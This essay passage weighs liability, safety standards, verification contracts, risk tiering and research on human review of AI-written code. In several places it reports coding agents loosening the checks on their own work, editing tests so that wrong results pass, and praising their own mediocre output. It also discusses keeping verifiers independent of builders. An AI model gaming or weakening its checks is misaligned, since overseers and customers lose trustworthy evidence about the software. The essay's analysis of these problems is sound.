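Seemann took a harder line in a March 2026 post on the ploeh blog, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* The post calls being unaware of the code "fundamentally risky" and warns engineers that they will be blamed for it. Nobody can punish a language model. The company that made the model will say it never intended the model to be used without supervision, and the manager will say the engineer was paid to understand the technical side.

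The post's example is James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal. Liang pleaded guilty to taking part in a deliberate fraud, so the case is a weak precedent for an honest engineer whose agents made a mistake.

By October, Seemann had become more open to code that no one reads but still worried about liability. In the later essay, an imagined defendant tells a judge that the model wrote the bug, and the judge answers that the defendant approved the release. This would happen even if the unattended process made fewer errors than any human team, because it would still make some.

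The Stanford essay focuses more on companies and their customers. It asks whether the three engineers, the AI provider or the seller would be liable if a security product failed because of an error no human saw. It also doubts that customers could judge an honest account of how the product was made. They would learn that agents wrote it, that other agents tested it against replicas, and that the satisfaction score was above the threshold. But no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and no procurement checklist covers whether the two sets of agents share blind spots. The contract still contains the same "as is" disclaimer that software companies have used for decades.

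According to the essay, existing legal frameworks "assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work". The actual rules are more varied than that.

### What the safety standards require

Engineers who build dangerous systems have long used independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks that the developers built the right system and built it correctly. The current edition of the engineering standard IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2025) sets out these checks and varies them with the level of integrity the system needs.

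NASA distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Roughly, this means that the people who check the software did not build it, and the developers do not control the checkers' decisions or budget. IEEE 1012 does not require all of this of everyone who uses it. Its 2012 edition defines independent verification in an "informative" annex, which means guidance (IEEE, 2012). Customers and regulators decide when to require independent verification. NASA's *SWE-141*, for example, requires it for the agency's top category of projects, for some in the next category, and for any others that a senior official selects.

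IEEE 1012 describes independent verification and was written with human teams in mind, but it doesn't require them to read every line. An unattended pipeline could try to apply the same principle. *Who Verifies the Builder?* translates managerial independence into a rule that the process building the software may not start, configure or stop the verifier. Socket's agents would break that rule because they loosened some of the checks on their own work, and using a model from another company would not change that.

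DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, comes closer to requiring a human reader. It isn't strictly a law, but an advisory circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells new applicants to use it. The standard sets objectives according to how bad a failure would be, and for some of them the checker must be independent. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives these counts for the three most demanding levels:

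| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |

LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from another toolmaker, explains that independent reviews, analyses and tests must be done by individuals who did not help develop the item. A second agent is not an individual in that sense. But DO-178C also lets a tool take over some of this work. LDRA notes that the company using the tool must first qualify it under a companion standard, DO-330, by producing evidence that it does the job reliably.

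DO-178C therefore requires independent verification, normally by people, though qualified tools can do it instead. A model whose verdicts change from run to run, as those of Roy's panel did, would probably have trouble qualifying. A proof checker is more likely to qualify. Neither standard would normally apply to a company that sells online document storage.

### The European Union's new liability rules

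The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers far more software. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may reasonably expect or that the law requires. A company would owe the same compensation for a defect whether its staff had read every line of the code or none of it. The directive does not require human reading or independent verification.

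The directive also answers part of the Stanford essay's question about who is liable. The injured person can claim from the manufacturer, which would normally be the company and not its three engineers. The supplier of the coding model would probably not be liable unless the model was a component of the product. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley gives a similar general answer in Stanford Law School's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*, saying that liability usually falls on whoever deploys the technology, who may then have a claim against the model's maker. "As is" disclaimers don't work against injured people under the directive, because contracts can't limit or exclude the liability it imposes.

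However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. If an agent's update erased someone's family photographs, that person could claim unless a free backup existed. The contractor reading the "Salaries" folder is a data leak, which falls under privacy law instead. If a flaw in StrongDM's product let an intruder wipe a company's database, the company would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

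A company could be at a disadvantage in court if nobody there has read its code. If the claim is plausible, the company has to hand over relevant evidence, and the court can require it in a form that people can understand. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company may try to rebut the presumption, but without anyone who has read the code, it will have to rely on its agents' explanations. However, a pipeline that stores every test result may leave better evidence than a reviewer who only clicked "approve".

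A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so not having read the code is no defense if a competent reader would have found the fault. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, which matters to a team that releases many times a day.

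These rules apply to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, because the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The EU has not postponed the date, but a directive generally binds private companies only through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In September, the lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania were the only member states that had finished, while twelve others had drafts.

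Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, and the law covers apps and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Someone who wants to stop reading code can accept all of this. If a company pays for the harm its software does, regardless of how the software was made, it has a reason to choose whichever method does less harm. An executive can also take responsibility for a release based on good evidence, much as executives sign accounts without checking every invoice. The Stanford essay suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction scores or the accuracy of its replicas, but it found no vendor that had done so. Insurers have no category for such software, and investors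 would see the warranty as taking on liability voluntarily.

Making someone responsible for code doesn't ensure that they read it. Seemann expects that "people will play the odds", and compares releasing unread code to using Tesla's self-driving system, which the Danish traffic authority approved in June 2026. Under the approval, the driver is still ultimately responsible for the car and is expected to pay attention. An engineer who signs off on a release is in much the same position, and can sign without reading any of the code.

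## The case for human approval of specifications and evidence

People who take the middle position accept that engineers will sign off on code they haven't read, but want a better basis for that approval than trust. Before agents write any code, a person would approve what they will build and what will count as proof that it works. A person would also approve each release that could do serious harm.

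Part of the case for human approval of specifications is that reviewing finished code comes too late. Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong*, a post by a company that sells developer tools, cites David Poll's view that the real purpose of review is to decide whether a change belongs in the product. Aviator agrees, but thinks a 500-line diff is the wrong place to decide this because someone has already made the decision by the time the diff exists. Photoroom's *Senior Claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* applies the same reasoning to responsibility. It argues that engineers who can only approve work at the end take the blame for something they didn't control, and that rejecting work at that stage feels like holding everyone up.

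In the folder example, deciding whether contractors should see subfolders takes a minute while the request is still one sentence, but deciding after an agent has built the feature may mean rebuilding it.

### The Verification Contract

*Who Verifies the Builder?*, by Sion Israel Sion and Alain April of the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, gives the most detailed version of this position. Their "Verification Contract" accompanies the specification and states what must be demonstrated before the software is accepted. For each requirement, it lists guarantees, which are claims precise enough to prove false, and the evidence each guarantee needs.

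One sample requirement is that users can read only their own documents. One guarantee under this requirement is that no request by user A ever returns a document belonging to user B, whether A tries to open, list, search for or export it. The evidence includes tests that try many sequences of requests, and tests that detect every error deliberately planted in the permission checks.

An agent on the verifying side, not the building side, can draft the contract from the specification. If the specification is ambiguous, the agent records an open question instead of choosing an answer. A person approves the contract before the builder starts, so the builder can't adjust the claims to fit what it has made.

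A contract for the folder-sharing change might look like this:

| Guarantee | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The contractor can open every file in the shared folder | Ordinary tests with several types of file |
| No request by the contractor returns a file from anywhere else, including through search and export | Thousands of random request sequences; the tests detect every error planted in the access checks |
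| Access ends when the contract ends | Tests that move the clock past the end date and try every saved link |
| The contractor cannot share the folder with anyone else | Tests of every sharing command from a contractor's account |

An open question below the table might be whether sharing a folder also shares the folders inside it. The product manager has to answer that before approving the contract, which is probably the best chance anyone will get to notice that doing so could expose a confidential subfolder, such as "Salaries".

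### Keeping the verifier independent

Verification then has two phases. In the first, a verifying agent receives the specification, the contract and a description of the commands the software accepts, but not the code. It writes tests that nobody may change afterward. The tests reflect the verifier's own reading of the specification, and it can't adjust them to match the builder's code.

In the second phase, the verifier can read the code but not edit it. It plants small errors in a copy, writes new tests for any that the existing tests miss, and tries unusual inputs chosen from reading the code. For a critical guarantee, a formal proof can replace testing.

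When a test fails, the builder receives a counterexample listing the requests that caused the problem, what the software did and which guarantee it broke. In the folder example, a contractor might search for "bonus" and see a file from "Salaries" in the results. As with held-out scenarios, the builder never sees the test itself. The verifier doesn't suggest a fix, because Sion and April think a verifier that repairs code becomes a second builder, with a builder's incentives. After a fixed number of rounds, the process reports any guarantee that still fails.

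In their experiment, the tests written without seeing the code caught 27 planted faults that the later tests missed, and the later tests caught 7 that the earlier ones missed, counting each run separately. This supports writing tests before looking at the code, and suggests that the later tests are worth keeping too.

It is less clear that the verifier should be another company's model. Using one didn't help in Sion and April's experiment, but paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, reports from a developer's own logs that it did. Models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug, including one that let a user read another user's files. However, 12 of the 29 were reviews of a single large pull request, and some of the bugs were introduced by edits made between the two reviews. The article also doesn't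 report what a second Claude review of the same changes would have found, so the benefit may have come from reviewing the changes a second time, whichever model did it.

### What a person sees at release

At the end, the person receives an assurance report that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified and lists the supporting evidence. The report has no overall score, such as StrongDM's satisfaction measure, because Sion and April see no empirical basis for combining different kinds of evidence into one number.

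For the folder change, the report might contain:

- **Verified:** the contractor can open the shared files, and the tests detected all 40 errors planted in the access checks.
- **Violated:** access ends when the contract ends. A link saved on the last day still opened a file the next morning.
- **Not verified:** how long search results keep showing file names after access ends, because the test system has no copy of the live search index.

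The report would recommend blocking the release. A product manager could understand all of this without reading code, send the second item back, and decide whether the third is an acceptable risk.

Sion and April have not tested human approval with people. They gave the verifiers the specification directly, so nobody approved a contract or read an assurance report. But their results do show why a person should see more than a verdict. Every program the builder finished was correct, yet releasing only programs that passed every test would have blocked 14 of the 15 when the same model verified in both phases. A defect in the test setup caused six of these blocks, but the other eight remained after the researchers corrected it.

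This happened even though only 0.7% of the verifier's tests were genuinely wrong, because a single wrong test is enough to block a correct program. If a program has to pass 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

Someone who can see which test the builder disputes, and why, can often settle the dispute quickly. Doing so still takes time, though, and sometimes requires more technical knowledge than a product manager has.

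### A healthcare platform whose operator didn't read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who had to work in roughly this way. She runs a platform, built by coding agents, that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. She has no formal training in software engineering, so she could not realistically control the platform by reading all its code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, checked her account against six months of project records, including decision logs, audits and incident reports.

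She described each feature and approved or revised the proposed approach. Claude wrote the code, and another copy of Claude, which hadn't seen the conversation, reviewed it. She then tried the result on a private copy of the platform, and nothing went live without her approval. The agents had no access to the live system's data. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which answered without seeing one another's replies.

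She also chose which of the agents' proposed lessons went into a rulebook that the main coding agent reread at the start of every session. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she exercised control where the agents' work became permanent or could affect the business. She delegated the writing and most of the technical review but kept the authority to make important changes.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted, but the clearest failures involved things she couldn't. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and nothing reported a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks crashed and the other 90 passed, it would show 100%.

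In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure, repeatedly tried to repair it, and disrupted the practice's operations.

When the operator confirmed a problem, she had an agent fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She therefore had failures recreated on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. From the incidents, Ferris and Bonilla drew four things to establish about any check:

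- It observes the intended outcome, not a convenient substitute. For a backup, that could mean restoring it and opening a file.
- There is evidence that it ran.
- Missing results stay visible.
- A wrong result can't immediately set off something harmful.

They also compared her checks with four outside security references, including the US health-privacy rules, which she hadn't used in building them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. That is respectable for a system that grew by trial and error, but having a check for an item doesn't make the platform secure on that item.

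One case can't show that this way of working produces fewer defects than having a programmer read the code. There was no comparison project, and the operator helped create both the platform and the process for governing it, which may have made the account too favorable. The failures are more informative than the successes, because one case is enough to show that someone can receive reassuring evidence about a backup that may not exist.

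### Osmani's version

Addy Osmani used to advise people to review every line of generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) replaces that advice with two rules: every change gets some review, and a person owns the decision to ship it. An agent can do most of the reviewing on ordinary changes, while people and agents share it on sensitive ones. Osmani works on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and acknowledges that this gives him an interest in the question.

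Osmani expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once there is another good reason to trust that code. How soon this happens depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo failures that the checks miss. The storage company can fix a misplaced button in minutes, but it can't undo the disclosure if a contractor sees the salaries of everyone in the building. People would therefore probably go on reading access rules long after they stopped reading page layouts.

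Sion and April would handle the access rules differently from Osmani, who wants a person to read the code as part of the extra protection. They want stronger evidence for riskier requirements, such as tests that detect every planted error, but the person still inspects the contract instead of the code.

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) also recommends refusing to review a change unless it comes with a stated purpose, a diff of manageable size, the test output and proof that somebody ran it. Reviewers should read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code, because an agent can make a wrong result pass by editing the test. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) gives the example of an agent told to add GitHub as a login option. The screen has room for only three options, so the agent removes one that customers wanted. If it also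 edits the tests, they will all pass.

### Who decides which changes are risky

Osmani's rule for dividing up the work is "Tier by risk, not by author". A change to a setting gets an automatic style check and a glance. A change to payments gets the full set of tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by the person who owns that system. For the storage company, a scheme along these lines might be:

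| Change | Automatic checks | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | Style check and tests | Owns the change, but need not look at it |
| Add a way to sort files | Tests and one AI reviewer | Tries the feature |
| Let managers share folders with contractors | Independent verification against a contract | Approves the contract and the release, and reads the access rules |
| Change billing, or delete old customer files | All of the above, a second AI reviewer and a security check | Two people read the code, including the system's owner |

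*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) explains that a classifier model decides whether a change needs no human approver, one or two. Some files always need a human approver. According to paddo, these include the files for billing, the program's automatic updater and CI.

Anthropic offers customers a similar system, described in *Claude Approvals*. A team writes its rules in a policy file. A rule can depend on which files a change touches, on facts such as the change's length or who submitted it, or on a model's judgment of the risk. When several rules match a change, the strictest one applies.

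All of these methods can miss dangerous changes. A rule that flags changes to the access-control files won't catch a change to the search feature that reveals the names of private documents. A rule based on length will miss a one-line edit to a permission check. A classifier can also miss dangerous changes. If 50 of 1,000 changes are dangerous and it recognizes 90% of those, five will be released without the human review they needed.

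A person who assigned every tier by reading the code would have to read all of it. Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes confirming the ones they consider safe, and reads the dangerous ones carefully. It may take less effort to assign the tier when someone writes the request, since "share a folder with a contractor" is obviously sensitive before any code exists. File rules would still help with harmless-sounding requests that lead an agent into sensitive code.

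The rules also need protection from agents, since Socket's agents loosened their own checks seven times. Claude Approvals uses the policy already in the main code, so a pull request can't loosen the rule that applies to it. But an agent could loosen the rule in one pull request and benefit in the next, unless changes to the policy file are in the top tier.

Anthropic also warns customers about several ways a change can merge without anyone but its author looking at it. The author can count as a required approver, so a rule that requires one human approver may not add a second reader. If a rule requires no human approvers, a change written by a bot can merge unseen. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't automatically start a review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change.

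### Whether people will examine the evidence

Someone who approves code without reading it may also approve an assurance report without reading it. The Socket reviewer who approved 502 pull requests without requesting a change would have had a report to read for each one. Sion and April acknowledge that only a study with real users could show whether their report leads to better release decisions than ordinary test results do.

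Reviewing the evidence also doesn't teach the approver how the code works. Osmani once merged a feature for marking favorites after its tests passed and it seemed fine in the browser. A couple of days later, he wanted to change what happened when a user tapped the icon, but found that he couldn't explain how the feature worked and had to go through it step by step. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, thinks some of the slowness of reading and discussing other people's code was useful, because that was how people found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked.

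Supporters of the middle position can reply that people would have far less to approve. At ten minutes per merge, the two-person team would need about 155 hours a month to review all 931 of its merges, but only about 16 to review the riskiest tenth, which it could manage. An assurance report also lists specific gaps that someone reading a diff would have to notice unaided.

Approvers may still become less attentive if nearly every report is clean. A team could check for this, much as the healthcare operator checked her tests, by occasionally slipping in a report with a known gap, such as no evidence about old links, and recording whether the approver notices.

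### When the specification becomes as long as the program

Another objection is that a specification detailed enough to settle everything would be about as long as the code. Suppose a feature involves 200 independent yes-or-no decisions, and the specification settles 170 of them. The agent makes the other 30, so more than a billion versions of the feature (2³⁰) would satisfy the specification. Narrowing these to one would require somebody to settle all 200 decisions, which more or less means writing the program in English.

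Sion and April reply that the size of a contract depends on the number of requirements and risks, not on the amount of code. That is often true. The requirement "No request by the contractor returns a file from anywhere else" is one line, while the code that enforces it may be spread over dozens of files. Many of the 30 open decisions also won't matter, such as whether contractors are sorted by name or date.

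However, requirements interact. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Some of the faults that the builder's tests missed in the experiment involved interactions, such as whether the protection against charging twice still works after a customer logs out and back in. One service had only ten requirements, yet after a pilot the researchers had to revise its specification to state four interactions precisely. A contract for a large product will either grow much faster than its list of requirements or leave many interactions out, and even a specification written in logic can contain errors.

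The approver therefore has to choose which decisions to write down, and can't include one that nobody has thought of. Sion and April's framework handles these cases after release, by turning an incident that contradicts an assumption into a new guarantee or open question in the contract. For the "Salaries" folder, the contract would change after a contractor had opened it.

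## How well human reviewers find defects

People on all sides of this argument rely on some estimate of how likely a person is to notice a fault by reading code. To measure that chance, a researcher has to know how many faults the code contained:

detection rate = faults the reviewer caught ÷ faults present

Most studies of code review count comments, approvals or hours without establishing how many faults were present, so they can't measure what share of the faults reviewers find. A reviewer who reports ten faults has a detection rate of 100% if the code contained ten, but only 20% if it contained fifty.

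### Before AI: inspections and pull requests

Fagan's 1976 inspections had six stages: planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. Monperrus writes that they could take up to 3% of a project's total effort, which people considered high. That is less than the 10–15% of working hours he gives for modern code review, though the two figures measure different things.

Pull request reviews, such as Google's typical review of a 24-line change, skip most of these stages. Results for one kind of review are therefore weak evidence about the other. A Fagan inspection might catch most defects while a colleague's quick look at a diff catches very few.

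Older studies suggest that pull request reviews find few defects. Most of the Microsoft programmers in Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study wanted review to find defects, but according to Monperrus, reviewers' comments were mainly style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent. In 2015 Czerwonka and colleagues, also studying Microsoft, concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs". Monperrus takes "bugs" to mean deep logic errors, and reports that Czerwonka's group valued review mainly for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

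A low share of comments about defects doesn't prove that reviewers miss most defects, because a typical change may have several awkward names and no bugs. Authors may also check their work more carefully when they know a colleague will read it, which a count of comments doesn't measure. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, cite earlier research that links participation in review to better software afterward. They also cite findings that a change's size and its spread across files affect how well reviewers detect defects. For example, a reviewer may miss a fault in a 2,000-line change that they would catch in a 24-line one.

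Monperrus also cites Czerwonka and colleagues when he argues that people rubber-stamp code written by agents. Their paper came out years before coding agents existed, so it isn't evidence of how people review agents' work.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) repeats a common claim that AI has nearly doubled the time it takes to review a pull request. The number comes from a June 2025 analysis by Faros, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Faros collected activity logs from over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams and compared each team's two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most. Review time per pull request was 91% higher in the quarters with the most AI use. Developers also merged 98% more pull requests in those quarters, and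 the average pull request was 154% larger.

These are correlations, and other things may have changed in the same period. The figure is also weak evidence about agents, because most of the developers in the data used AI only for autocomplete.

The extra review time also cannot all have been spent reading. If it were, 98% more pull requests at 91% more time each would mean about 3.8 times as much reviewing (1.98 × 1.91), and someone who used to review for five hours a week would now review for 19. Much of the increase is probably time that changes spent waiting for a reviewer. Even if it were all reading, time per line would have fallen by about a quarter, because the size of the changes grew faster than the review time (1.91 ÷ 2.54 ≈ 0.75).

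Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, reports a much larger increase in median time in review, at 441.5%. This figure comes from systems such as Jira, which record how long a task stays in each stage, so it doesn't measure hours spent reading. The median wait for a first review grew 156.6%. Faros warns that its two reports cover different samples, so the rise from 91% to 441.5% is not a trend.

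The same report found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review by either a person or an AI. This is a relative increase, so if 10% had gone unreviewed before, about 13% would now. Incidents per pull request more than tripled. Faros attributes the increase in incidents to the quality of the code arriving for review, and its data can't show how many incidents a less hurried reviewer would have prevented.

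### How long a week's code takes to read

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organizations. One said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and added, "There is really no way to read it." The quotation doesn't make clear whether this was one developer's output or a team's.

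Another interviewee had submitted more than 100,000 lines of code in six months, or about 3,800 a week, without writing any by hand. The table shows how many hours it would take to read these amounts at three assumed speeds. The right speed depends on the code and how closely the reader examines it.

| Lines per week | At 100 lines an hour | At 200 lines an hour | At 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
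| 300 | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 45 minutes |
| 3,800 | 38 hours | 19 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 hours | 50 hours | 25 hours |
| 20,000 | 200 hours | 100 hours | 50 hours |

One person would have to read 500 lines an hour, or about one every seven seconds, to get through 20,000 lines in a 40-hour week, and could do nothing else. Three people reading 200 lines an hour each could finish in the same week, but it would take most of their time.

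One organization in the study by Lyu and colleagues went from about 4 million lines of AI-written code a year to a projected 15 million a month. At 200 lines an hour, reading 15 million lines would take 75,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 470 people. The interviewee there could not say how much the extra code was worth.

Some of this code is unnecessary. The interviewee who described the 10,000 to 20,000 lines also found the same 1,000 lines in two places, next to an unused function. A team could have agents remove duplicates before review, or reject changes above a certain size. These measures would help, but they would have to cut 90% of a week's 20,000 lines to bring the reading down to ten hours at 200 lines an hour.

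### How many developers read everything

Roy writes that 69% of professional developers carefully review every change an agent makes and that 75% read every line. He cites *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), a study based on 45-minute observations of 13 experienced developers working with agents and a survey of 99 others.

The 69% is nine of the 13 people Huang and colleagues watched, and all nine were working in areas they knew well. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, watched how the program behaved and did not necessarily review the code. The last had no agent-written code to review. The 75% may be the same nine people divided by the 12 who did have such code, but that is a guess. One respondent to the survey said they would "read every line of code before accepting".

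So neither percentage is a good estimate for developers in general. The sessions also took place between August and October 2025, when agents were less capable. People may also review more carefully when a researcher is watching.

Data from GitHub covers far more changes, but the results depend heavily on definitions. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen toward 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. They note that another study found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer does less.

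The measured amount of independent review also depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. Earlier research cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by that developer, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agents' pull requests got either more independent review than human ones or less, depending on how they classified this developer.

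*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) treats every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because the records don't show whether the approver read the code carefully and found nothing or just clicked "approve".

### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure detection directly by giving developers a mix of correct AI-written changes and ones with known faults, then recording which they approve. They could vary the time allowed and the size of the changes. The recent studies closest to this question do not measure detection. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts review activity but does not assess how effective the reviews were.

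*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides indirect evidence, from a company with a "2x" mandate, on whether reviewers let more faulty code through when AI wrote it. If they did, developers should have had to fix that code more often. Within seven days of merging an AI-labeled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than with repairs in particular.

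This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers call it only suggestive. They couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change or something unrelated. They also counted only fixes made by the same author within 14 days. If a contractor opened the "Salaries" folder three months later and a colleague fixed the access rules, that fix would not be counted.

Shen and colleagues tested three AI models as reviewers on 90 patches that the researchers had labeled correct or wrong. At every setting, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Without human results on the same patches, the experiment doesn't show whether people would do better or would catch the faults that the models missed.

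### Why practitioners think review is failing

Agarwal and colleagues looked for explanations in what developers say publicly. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, removed irrelevant ones, and used a language model to label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. They then used the labels to build a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

Developers often complain about the volume of code they have to review. Some also say that they enjoy writing code and dislike reviewing it, so the change in their work leaves them disengaged or burned out. Open-source maintainers complain that strangers send them large amounts of poor AI-written code, which takes far more effort to judge than to produce. Others worry that hurried reviews teach people less about the code, which makes their next reviews worse.

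Lyu and colleagues' interviewees also said that agents' code can be harder to read. One said that agents write very long functions and keep adding "if" statements to them, even when they wrote the original structure themselves. Another complained that the burden of checking a change had moved from the person submitting it to the person receiving it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how the team organizes review. That is plausible, but their evidence is opinions posted online. Early adopters and companies selling tools write a disproportionate share of these posts, and AI may have written some of them. Popularity on Reddit is also weak evidence of a cause. The study is most useful as a list of things to test, such as whether capping the size of changes raises the detection rate.

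### Approving code without understanding it

Experimental evidence supports one of these worries. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the files directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that chatbot users had to write or adapt the code themselves.

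The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code from memory, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
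| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is probably the least important, since people recognize code they typed themselves. It is more worrying that agent users often couldn't tell what a piece of their own program was for, which they would need to know to repair it. But they predicted the effects of changes about as well as the chatbot users, a task close to what a reviewer has to do.

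The students then had 20 minutes to extend their programs with a new way to win, colored symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. Balepur and colleagues estimate that agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with a better program but lost about 20 from understanding it less, so the two effects nearly canceled out.

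Students who reviewed the agent's edits more closely showed better understanding. The seven who accepted at least some edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let some through by sending their next prompt averaged 62%. However, the more careful students also knew more about web programming beforehand, and both groups were very small.

The experiment used GPT-4.1, an old model, and a small game that the students had no reason to maintain. It also compared writing code with supervising an agent, so it can't show how much a professional learns by reviewing a colleague's change. But it suggests that a team can't assume its members understand code just because they approved it.

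### What a reader with enough time adds

The best-supported benefits of careful human review are more maintainable code and people who understand it. A reviewer can notice that an agent has written the same 1,000 lines twice, which no ordinary test would report because both copies work. A reviewer can also ask a colleague about something nobody wrote down. One interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues does this to learn why code looks the way it does, and points out that the model "has no way to ask". Careful reviewers surely catch some serious defects too, but nobody has a good estimate of how many they catch in agents' code.

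Reviewers who give each line enough time can read much less code. At 200 lines an hour, someone who reviews for five hours a week can read 1,000 lines. That is 10% of the week's code if there are 10,000 lines and 5% if there are 20,000. Reading all 20,000 lines in the same five hours would leave less than one second per line.

A team can choose which lines to read without knowing the detection rate exactly. Rearranging the earlier condition for when reading is worthwhile gives the lowest rate that would justify it:

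h > C ÷ (p × D)

Suppose a 400-line change takes two hours to review, at $100 an hour, and has a 2% chance of containing a fault that every automatic check missed. If the change affects access rules and a fault would expose salary files and cost the company $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000, so the $200 review pays for itself when the reviewer catches more than 10% of such faults. Even a mediocre reviewer would be a good investment here, provided that the team gives that person the two hours. If the change affects only the layout of a help page and a fault would cost $500, the expected loss is $10, and even a perfect reviewer would not be worth $200.

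## Whether software can grade subjective quality

A test can confirm that the "Share" button works, but not that the screen around it is clear or that the next developer will be able to change the code behind it without breaking something else. Keeping code easy to work on is one of the better-supported benefits of human review, so if no software can grade it, that is a good reason to keep a human reviewer.

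Subjective quality is hard to test because an ordinary test needs a right answer to compare with. A test can check whether a contractor can open a file, but before it can check whether a manager will notice that someone is an outsider, somebody has to decide what noticing means and which managers count. Whether code will be easy to change is also hard to test, because it depends on changes that nobody has requested yet.

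A model judge with a rubric can still grade subjective quality. But its grades have to match those of the people whose taste matters, and keep matching once agents start optimizing for high grades.

### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran's account of a system that grades web page design. Rajasekaran had noticed that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is obviously mediocre, so the system uses one agent, the generator, to build a page and another, the evaluator, to grade it. The evaluator is also a language model and tends to grade other models' work generously, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

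Rajasekaran replaced the question "Is this design beautiful?" with four criteria:

- Design quality: the colors, lettering, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- Originality: the page shows deliberate choices. Unmodified template parts fail, and so do telltale signs of AI such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: the spacing, contrast and color combinations are technically sound.
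- Functionality: people can work out what the page does and complete a task without guessing.

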